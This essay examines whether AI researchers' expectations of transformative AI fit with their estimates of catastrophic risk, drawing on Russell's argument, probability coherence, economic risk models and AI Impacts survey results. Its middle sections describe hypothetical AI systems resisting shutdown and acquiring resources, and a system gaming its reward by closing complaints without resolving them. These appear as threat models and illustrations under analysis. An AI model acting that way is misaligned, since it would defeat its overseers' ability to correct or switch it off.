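# Do AI researchers' beliefs about AI's impact and AI's dangers fit together?

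## What it would mean for these beliefs to fit together

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect AI to transform society, and many of them also think it could go disastrously wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Calling these beliefs inconsistent could mean several different things, most of which depend on a few technical terms.

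### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The phrase comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed), where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Software that did the work of most scientists and packed a century of invention into a decade would qualify, but a very popular phone app would not. The change may be good or bad. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, missing how large the change has to be. So a researcher who agrees that AI will be "transformative" may have something much smaller in mind.

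*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a looser term for AI at or above human level across most intellectual work. Such a system could, for example, take over an accountant's job one day and a paralegal's the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities separately. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

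Researchers can define the same term differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as systems that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues define it much more strictly, as unaided machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two researchers may therefore give different dates for HLMI only because they define it differently.

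*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. An AI-designed pandemic that killed most people would count, and so would a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Biased hiring software does real harm, but not nearly enough to count. In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts.

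The *alignment problem* is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service system for every complaint it closes. The system may learn to close complaints without resolving them, because the company used closed complaints as a stand-in for resolved ones.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals. For example, neither a system that runs a warehouse nor one that proves theorems can finish its job if someone switches it off, and both would do better with more computing power. A capable enough version of either might therefore resist shutdown or try to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it those goals.

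### From impact to risk, to policy, to one's own work

A researcher who expects AI to have an enormous impact need not expect it to pose a serious risk. The researcher might think that engineers will solve the alignment problem as they develop AI, much as they learned to build boilers that rarely explode. Inferring serious risk from enormous impact requires a further premise about how very capable systems behave. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tries to supply one by arguing that such a system gives people what they ask for rather than what they want.

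Believing in the risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may think that useful safety research has to wait for better systems to study, that a slowdown would hand the lead to a more careless developer, or that getting the benefits sooner is worth the danger. "Do more about safety" can also mean at least two things, giving safety research more priority and slowing AI progress. About 70% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it gets. They split on the pace of progress, with 35% saying that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity and 38% saying that faster progress would. Most also called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally rate work on it today as more valuable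 than work on other AI problems. These two answers can be consistent, because how much a problem matters is a separate question from how much another year of work on it would achieve.

The step from wanting a policy to changing one's own work differs from the earlier steps because it goes from a wish to an action. Philosophers call the clear failures here means-end incoherence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. A language-model researcher can want the field to spend more on safety without being incoherent in this way. She is incoherent only if she intends to bring the change about, believes that this requires her to switch topics, and does not intend to switch.

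A person can be consistent in one respect and not in another. For example, a researcher might put the risk at 10%, sign an open letter asking for a pause, and spend the same month training a larger model. His estimate is reasonably consistent with signing it, but his work may conflict with the letter. Another researcher might give probabilities that do not add up and still devote her career to safety.

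### Contradiction, bad arithmetic and loose association

In the strictest sense, beliefs fail to fit together when they contradict each other. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, but both can see that he can't consistently hold both. Coherence is an attractive test for AI researchers' beliefs because nobody has to know the true level of risk to apply it. This also limits the test. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million because he has badly misjudged the evidence is wrong, perhaps dangerously so, but he may still be perfectly coherent in the narrow sense that Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe.

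Beliefs about the future of AI mostly come in degrees, though, and for degrees of belief the usual standard is the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2001) sets out the one formula needed here: the probability of S given T equals the probability of both together, divided by the probability of T. Now suppose a researcher gives 90% to AGI arriving this century, and 5% to catastrophe if it does. Rearranging the formula,

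P(AGI and catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.

So she must put the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at 4.5% or higher. It could be higher because a less general system might also cause one. If she answers 1%, her three answers are inconsistent.

She can make her beliefs coherent by changing any one of the three numbers. She can raise the 1% to 4.5%, cut the 5% to about 1.1%, or cut the 90% to 20%. Pointing out the mismatch therefore may not make her more worried.

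Why call the 1% a mistake, rather than just an odd opinion? The classic answer is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person and together guarantee a loss. Suppose the researcher treats her probabilities as prices:

- She sells, for 1 dollar, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if AGI arrives this century and causes a catastrophe.
- She buys, for 5 dollars, a ticket that pays 100 dollars in the same event, with her money back if AGI does not arrive.
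- She buys, for 4.50 dollars, a ticket that pays 5 dollars if AGI arrives.

If AGI arrives, the two 100-dollar tickets cancel out whether or not catastrophe follows, and her net loss is 3.50 dollars. If AGI does not arrive, she gets her 5 dollars back, loses the 4.50 dollars and keeps the 1 dollar, so her net loss is again 3.50 dollars. This loss is the difference between 4.5% and 1% of the 100-dollar stake.

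This argument has limits, because she could refuse to bet. The encyclopedia entry includes a case very close to hers, in which it would not be rational to offer to buy a bet on the destruction of all human life, however likely one thinks it is. The sure loss is better read as a sign that her probabilities could lead her to act against her own ends. The standard is also harsh, since it faults people for missing any logical consequence of their beliefs, and a researcher halfway through a long questionnaire may simply not have done the multiplication.

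Suppose she now corrects the 1% to 4.5% but adds that safety research is a low priority. Many people would find that alarming, but her beliefs would not violate any law of probability. They would contradict each other only if she also accepted some value judgement, such as that any risk of extinction above 1% outranks the field's other concerns. She may not accept it, perhaps because she discounts the distant future or cares far more about harms that AI is already doing. People who call her incoherent at this point are usually assuming she holds values that she hasn't stated.

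A much weaker standard comes from political science. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, asked how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the rest, and he called this predictability *constraint*. For example, if an American opposed expanding Social Security, an observer could guess that he also opposed steeply progressive income taxes. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate, using a coefficient on which 0 means no association. The average coefficient between pairs of domestic issues was .53 for the candidates and .23 for the public. Some of the public's views looked plainly inconsistent. People who favoured more government welfare services, for instance, tended to be *more* insistent on cutting taxes. Converse thought people can honestly hold two inconsistent opinions if they lack the background to see that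 the two are connected. Coppock and Green (2022) cite an estimate that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold constrained opinions in this sense.

A person who breaks such a pattern has not necessarily made an error. Converse thought that constraint came more from social life than from psychology, and least from logic. People pick up beliefs in packages and learn which ones go together, often without learning why. His example is the Shakers, a celibate, plainly dressed religious community that had withdrawn from the world but prized new technology, including a prototype washing machine. This baffled visitors who knew the Amish, but the Shakers' beliefs did not conflict. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) argue in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that how worrying a lack of constraint is depends on whether constraint comes from principled reasoning or from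 social pressure. Similarly, if AI researchers who expect AGI soon also tend to fear it, they may have reasoned from one belief to the other or picked up both from the same colleagues.

Converse also described a dynamic version of constraint, which is whether a change in one belief forces a compensating change in another. This version has been studied much less, but it is the one that matters for persuasion. For example, someone might convince a researcher that AGI will come twenty years sooner than she thought without changing her estimate of the risk.

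### What published totals can prove

Most surveys publish totals for each question and leave out the answers of each person. Sometimes the totals are enough to prove that two views overlap. If a% of a sample agree with one statement and b% of the same sample agree with another, then (100 − a)% reject the first and (100 − b)% reject the second. Even if those are entirely different people, everyone left over accepts both, so the overlap is at least

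a + b − 100 (in per cent), or zero if that comes out negative.

It can be no larger than the smaller of a and b.

The true overlap is known for the survey by Grace and colleagues. Of their respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones (the net optimists), and 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The formula implies that at least 26.1% did both. The actual figure is about 33%, because 48.4% of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the bound was correct but rather loose. The answers also show some constraint in Converse's sense. About 78% of the respondents who were not net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of the optimists.

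Often the totals don't show whether the same researchers hold both beliefs. In the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 35% preferred slower progress. These add up to only 73%, so the two groups need not overlap at all. Perhaps every researcher who wanted slower progress was also in the worried group, or perhaps none was.

Averages are worse still, because they can look incoherent when every individual is coherent. Imagine two researchers:

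| | Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe if AGI comes | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 55% | 26% | 3.5% |

The estimates in each person's row multiply out correctly, but the averages in the bottom row do not, since 55% of 26% is about 14%, four times the average overall estimate. A reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that these people's estimates were inconsistent. Averages can also look consistent when individual estimates are not, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

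In real surveys, different people may also have answered the two questions. Grace and colleagues asked one random group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, since occupations are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect a *framing effect*, in which the wording or order of questions changes the answers, though they say they do not know. Whatever the cause, the gap does not show that any individual researcher holds both views.

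Asking the same person both questions is the obvious way to check whether their beliefs fit together, but it can also change how well they fit. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without telling them the items were connected. When the students filled in the questionnaire again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent, although nobody had argued with them in between. Having the related ideas in mind at about the same time seems to have been enough to cause the change.

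## The argument that expecting powerful AI commits a researcher to concern

The argument that AI's power makes it dangerous is about as old as the field. In a 1951 broadcast, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Russell quotes the passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* and notes that Turing considered the option of switching the machines off but had little confidence in it.

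The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the resulting "explosion" would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He opened his better-known 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote that paper usually leave out both the opening and the proviso, according to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*. Good expected an enormous change, wanted it soon and worried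 about how it would go, and these views were consistent.

### The premises

These early statements don't explain why an intelligent machine would be hard to control. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave an explanation in a short 2014 essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine". He was responding to a debate that began with Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, who had described the fear of AI as a religious story laid over ordinary software. Russell's argument needs no conscious or malicious machines, only machines that are very good at making decisions. It goes roughly like this:

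1. AI research will produce systems that make better decisions than people across most of what matters.
2. Such a system will pursue an objective that its designers gave it.
3. The designers will leave out of that objective some things that people care about.
4. Almost any objective gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, so people may be unable to correct it afterwards.
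5. Nobody will have fixed this by the time such systems exist.

The situation described in the third premise is dangerous because of how optimisation works. Russell points out that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, since even a tiny gain on the objective outweighs any loss on something the objective leaves out. For example, a hospital scheduling system set up only to cut waiting times would not account for whether the nurses sleep.

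The fourth premise is instrumental convergence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses it to answer the common suggestion that people could just switch the machine off. He argues that a superintelligent system would already have thought of that, so switching it off would be no easier than beating the Go program AlphaGo by "just" putting stones on the right squares. He blames the whole problem on what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective, and he wants the field to replace that model.

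Russell leaves the fifth premise mostly unstated and has some hope that it is false. His essay compares alignment to containment, which is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research.

### Answering that the field will fail

The quickest way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to deny its first premise. Russell finds this strange coming from AI researchers, since human-level AI is their field's long-term goal. He mainly criticizes *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from the AI100 project, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

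The charge of inconsistency is fair against researchers who tell funders that human-level AI is achievable and tell worried outsiders that it isn't, but it applies less widely than Russell suggests. Many AI researchers work on speech recognition or route planning and have never promised anyone a superhuman machine. Similarly, a cancer biologist may doubt that a general cure exists and still spend thirty years on leukaemia.

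Russell also gives a historical example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction. This is one well-chosen case, and Lanier could answer it with the "AI winters", when researchers overpromised and funding collapsed. But it shows that an eminent expert's confidence that something is impossible deserves limited weight.

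The first premise has also become harder to deny. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers would confidently say AI will be unable to do for a long time.

### The 2016 exchange over Etzioni's survey

A researcher might instead accept that superhuman AI is possible but say it is too far away to worry about. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support this view with a one-question survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we will achieve Superintelligence". The question used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose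 the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey had no question about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They noted that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

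In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He praised the use of data and left the remaining disagreements to be settled over time.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a forecast of when something will arrive doesn't show whether it will be safe. But their own statistic combines mildly bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it can't show how many respondents feared extinction.

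The belief that powerful AI is far off can still be a reason for calm, but only if the solution won't take long to find. Russell imagines astronomers detecting an asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. People wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

### Probable danger and a small chance of it

People draw two conclusions from Russell's premises. The strong one is that powerful AI is *probably* dangerous, and the weak one is that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies much more safety work.

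The strong conclusion holds only if all five premises are likely to be true together. If a researcher gives each premise an 80% probability, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To get above 50%, she would have to give each premise about 87% on average. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, so her total probability of disaster could be higher.

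The weak conclusion still holds when the premises are much less certain. A sceptic who gives each of the five premises a 50% chance still arrives at a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In his 2014 essay, Russell requires even less, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

A risk that is merely more than infinitesimal is not enough to support the weak conclusion, since even one in a billion is more than infinitesimal. The conclusion also requires that the risk be large enough to compete with other problems and that more safety work now would reduce it. Suppose extra work would remove a tenth of the risk. With 8 billion people alive, removing a tenth of a 3% risk would prevent 24 million expected deaths. Removing a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk would prevent 800, and many ordinary health programmes can do as much. The value of present work is also open to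 doubt. In an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, summarised by AI Impacts, two thirds called Russell's problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Grace and colleagues' survey found a similar split.

### AI as a tool without goals

A system could be very good at answering questions without wanting anything. Etzioni has argued similarly, separating intelligence from autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". His reason, given in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell, is that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. The strongest form of this reply is that a program that predicts protein shapes doesn't plan anything, and developers who don't want a planner needn't build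 one.

Lanier adds that doing harm requires a physical means. If someone invents a cheap printable drone that kills people, he argues, society has to control it whether terrorists or an algorithm sends it out.

Russell agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Making a system more intelligent won't make it drop a bad objective, just as making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17. Leaving out a survival instinct doesn't help much either, because a system with almost any objective will treat its own survival as a sub-goal. As for Lanier's drones, Russell's 2014 essay notes that a capable system on the internet would already have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure.

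The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that it may well understand this, but nothing in its objective would make it care.

The tool reply works for systems that only answer questions. A researcher who relies on it to stay calm must also expect people to build nothing beyond such systems, but they already have. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did the whole job from one high-level prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it devised and tested several. The resulting model was poor, but the system had clearly done more than answer questions.

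### Safety as ordinary engineering

Many engineers would say that designers choose what to build, test it and throw out what fails. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was directing AI research at Facebook at the time, said AIs will not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risks that remain.

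Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a more technical case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network and use training to shape its responses directly, which no parent or government can do with a person. A related argument is that progress in AI will itself solve the control problem, so slowing AI also delays the solution.

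Russell replies that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. Pinker's argument is therefore a poor reason for the whole field to relax, though it can be a good reason for one researcher who believes that enough of her colleagues are working on the problem.

A deeper difficulty is that engineers ordinarily learn from accidents, and the fourth premise implies that the first serious AI accident might be irreversible. Conitzer says leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them. He also doubts that developers can safely hand the whole problem to AI. If they fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right without a clear idea of what might go wrong.

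Pope and Belrose's argument is the best of these because it explains why the third premise might not hold for present-day training. They still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and call it a tail risk worth considering. Their position is a good answer to the strong conclusion, but they concede much of what the weak one requires.

### Gradual and governable change

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the first premise. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that new AI capabilities affect the world only as fast as people adopt them, and that institutions can respond as this happens. A researcher who agrees can expect AI to transform society eventually without expecting a machine that outwits everyone.

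Conitzer quotes a 2026 post on recursive self-improvement from the AI company Anthropic, which makes a similar point. According to the post, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and it "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". But the post also encourages people to work out how to slow or pause the technology, so Anthropic did not treat slow social change as a reason not to worry.

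How much these bottlenecks matter depends on what AI becomes. Conitzer describes three possibilities:

- AI much like today's, only far better at things such as hacking and proving theorems.
- AI that also runs robots and factories by itself, but still reasons in terms people can follow.
- AI that understands the world in ways people can't follow at all.

Courts, clinical trials and elections would constrain the first kind of AI but might not constrain the others. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that the second outcome is likely and the third is not. This uncertainty is as much a problem for someone who confidently predicts disaster as for someone who rules it out.

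Slow change can also be badly governed. Russell's example is social media, where algorithms learned to win clicks by manipulating people's preferences while companies were putting them to ordinary commercial use. Conitzer tells a story about two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit tiny candles without trouble, and when only very large candles are on sale, both light those too out of habit. A field that advances in small steps could similarly come to take risks it would have refused at the start.

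### Benefits that are worth the risk

A researcher can also accept all five premises and still want to go ahead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out when that would be reasonable. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), while a yearly extinction risk δ leaves a chance e^(−δT) of surviving. If death has a utility of zero, society should choose the T that maximises

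e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Jones sets growth at 10% a year, compared with a historical 2%, and the extinction risk at 1% a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". The right side is then 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption instead of 6.

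How rich that is depends on how fast extra money stops mattering, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of life then rises slowly, and consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling and the value of life rises much faster, so consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. When Jones doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the right side falls to 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

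In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
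| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk because the average American is already at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite wealth is 7. Infinite consumption could add only the last seventh of the scale, and with Jones's discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway. The remaining gain is one fourteenth, or 7.1%. Longer lives make such a difference because the value of extra years isn't capped in this way.

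Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still accept very different risks. If both expected infinite consumption and no change in death rates, one could coherently accept a 93.4% risk and the other no more than 2.6%. Jones himself finds the high figures for logarithmic utility unappealing. His model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk. The model also implies that richer people, including well-paid AI researchers, should be more cautious because they have less to gain from extra consumption.

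Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts most of the weight on longer lives. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made a detailed case for taking the risk seriously, but he now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

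(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the same sum would give 33%.

This calculation counts only people who are alive now. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with Bostrom's warning that other important factors affect which timeline is best. When he allows for safety progress, many of his models favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

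Jones and Bostrom both imagine one decision-maker, but in practice several developers are competing. Conitzer models two developers, each of whom gains 1 from starting recursive self-improvement. Each process that starts causes expected damage r to each of them. If r is 1/4, both start and each has a net gain of 1/2. If r is 3/4, each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start, each has a net loss of 1/2. If r is 3/2, neither should start. A researcher who believes that r is about 3/4 can coherently keep building AI while campaigning for an agreement that would stop everyone, including her.

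None of this is a reason to neglect safety. Someone who would accept a 4% risk should still prefer a 2% risk if the reduction requires little sacrifice, and Jones says it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the danger. Russell adds that unmanaged risks can also destroy the benefits. For example, from 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

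### Expecting transformation and staying calm

Conitzer mentions AI researchers who agree, when asked, that AI will soon enough surpass people at every cognitive task, but who otherwise seem to live as before. The consistency argument doesn't show that these researchers are incoherent, because their forecast commits them only to something like its first premise. Researchers who expect transformation from many narrow systems aren't committed even to that premise.

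Researchers who expect powerful AI but think the risk is small need to believe that advanced AI won't pursue objectives of its own, that engineers will get its objectives right or catch the errors in time, or that change will be slow enough for institutions to keep control. They also need to be fairly sure of it. A researcher who gives superhuman AI an 80% chance and puts the overall risk from it below 1% must be almost 99% confident that at least one of these conditions will hold.

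She doesn't need to be that confident in any single one. If she gives each of the three an 80% chance, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%. But they probably wouldn't fail independently. A race to sell autonomous agents, for instance, would weaken all three at once, so the chance that all three fail would be higher than 0.8%.

A researcher who thinks the risk is substantial can still be calm about building AI if she values the benefits highly enough. But she can be calm about the amount of safety work only if she also believes that more of it would achieve little or that enough people are already doing it.

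## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, using nearly the same wording each time. The surveys cover when HLMI will arrive, how good or bad it will be and whether safety research deserves more effort, so we can use them to look for a link between expecting powerful AI and fearing it.

### Who answered

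The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people responded, about 21% of those invited. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from roughly 4,271 researchers contacted, or 17%.

In 2023 Grace and her colleagues added four publication venues and wrote to every author whose address they could find. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In a pilot, offering $50 had raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. Researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample, which makes it reasonable to compare the survey waves.

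Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. For example, respondents were randomly assigned to forecast the automation of either all tasks or all occupations, and to answer one of three questions about extinction. Random groups of this size should hold roughly the same views, so if two groups give different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing, the wording is the likely cause.

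The fieldwork for the 2023 wave is now old. Respondents answered in October of that year, a few months after the release of GPT-4. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 wave, with advanced AI described in the full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, so views on the pace of progress may have changed even more.

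### Hope and worry in the same person

In the main question about outcomes, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, nearly half of the 68% who were net optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that 59% of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes, and that 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

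Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. One in ten gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero.

This mixture of hope and worry is coherent. In 2022, respondents on average gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome, 26% to on balance good, 18% to neutral, 17% to on balance bad and 14% to extremely bad. A researcher who gave those answers would be a net optimist, with 50% on good outcomes and 31% on bad ones, but would still see about a one-in-seven chance of disaster. Someone can consistently think that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones and that the very worst ones are a serious possibility. She would contradict herself only if she also claimed something stronger, such as that AI will almost certainly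 turn out fine.

The median respondent also gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of HLMI. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then was 60%. For the first two years after HLMI, the medians were only 20% and 10%. So the typical respondent thought HLMI would probably bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, though perhaps not quickly, and gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

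Answers to one of the 2023 questions suggest how a researcher could hold both views. Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought they would often surprise people. The only trait with a median below an even chance was taking actions to attain power, which instrumental convergence predicts. Many researchers may therefore expect AI to be powerful and hard to predict but doubt that it will seek power, which would make it especially dangerous. Confirming this would require checking whether the respondents who doubted power-seeking also gave the low risk estimates.

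Respondents also worried more about other harms. When 1,345 of them rated eleven scenarios, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI whose goals were not set right ranked seventh by extreme concern. In another group, which was asked about other people's worries, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. This is in some tension with the median risk estimate of 5%, though a researcher can think that the public fears the wrong things and still see a real danger.

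### Earlier dates without higher risk estimates

The three survey waves allow a rough test of whether expecting powerful AI sooner makes researchers more worried. If it does, risk estimates should rise when the forecast dates move closer.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
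| Extremely bad outcomes, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcomes, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Want safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes did not change and the mean fell by 5 percentage points. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. From 2016 to 2022, the mean rose by 5 points while the date moved by only one year.

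Answers to the questions directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the most general version and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for a version about losing control of AI. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%, respectively.

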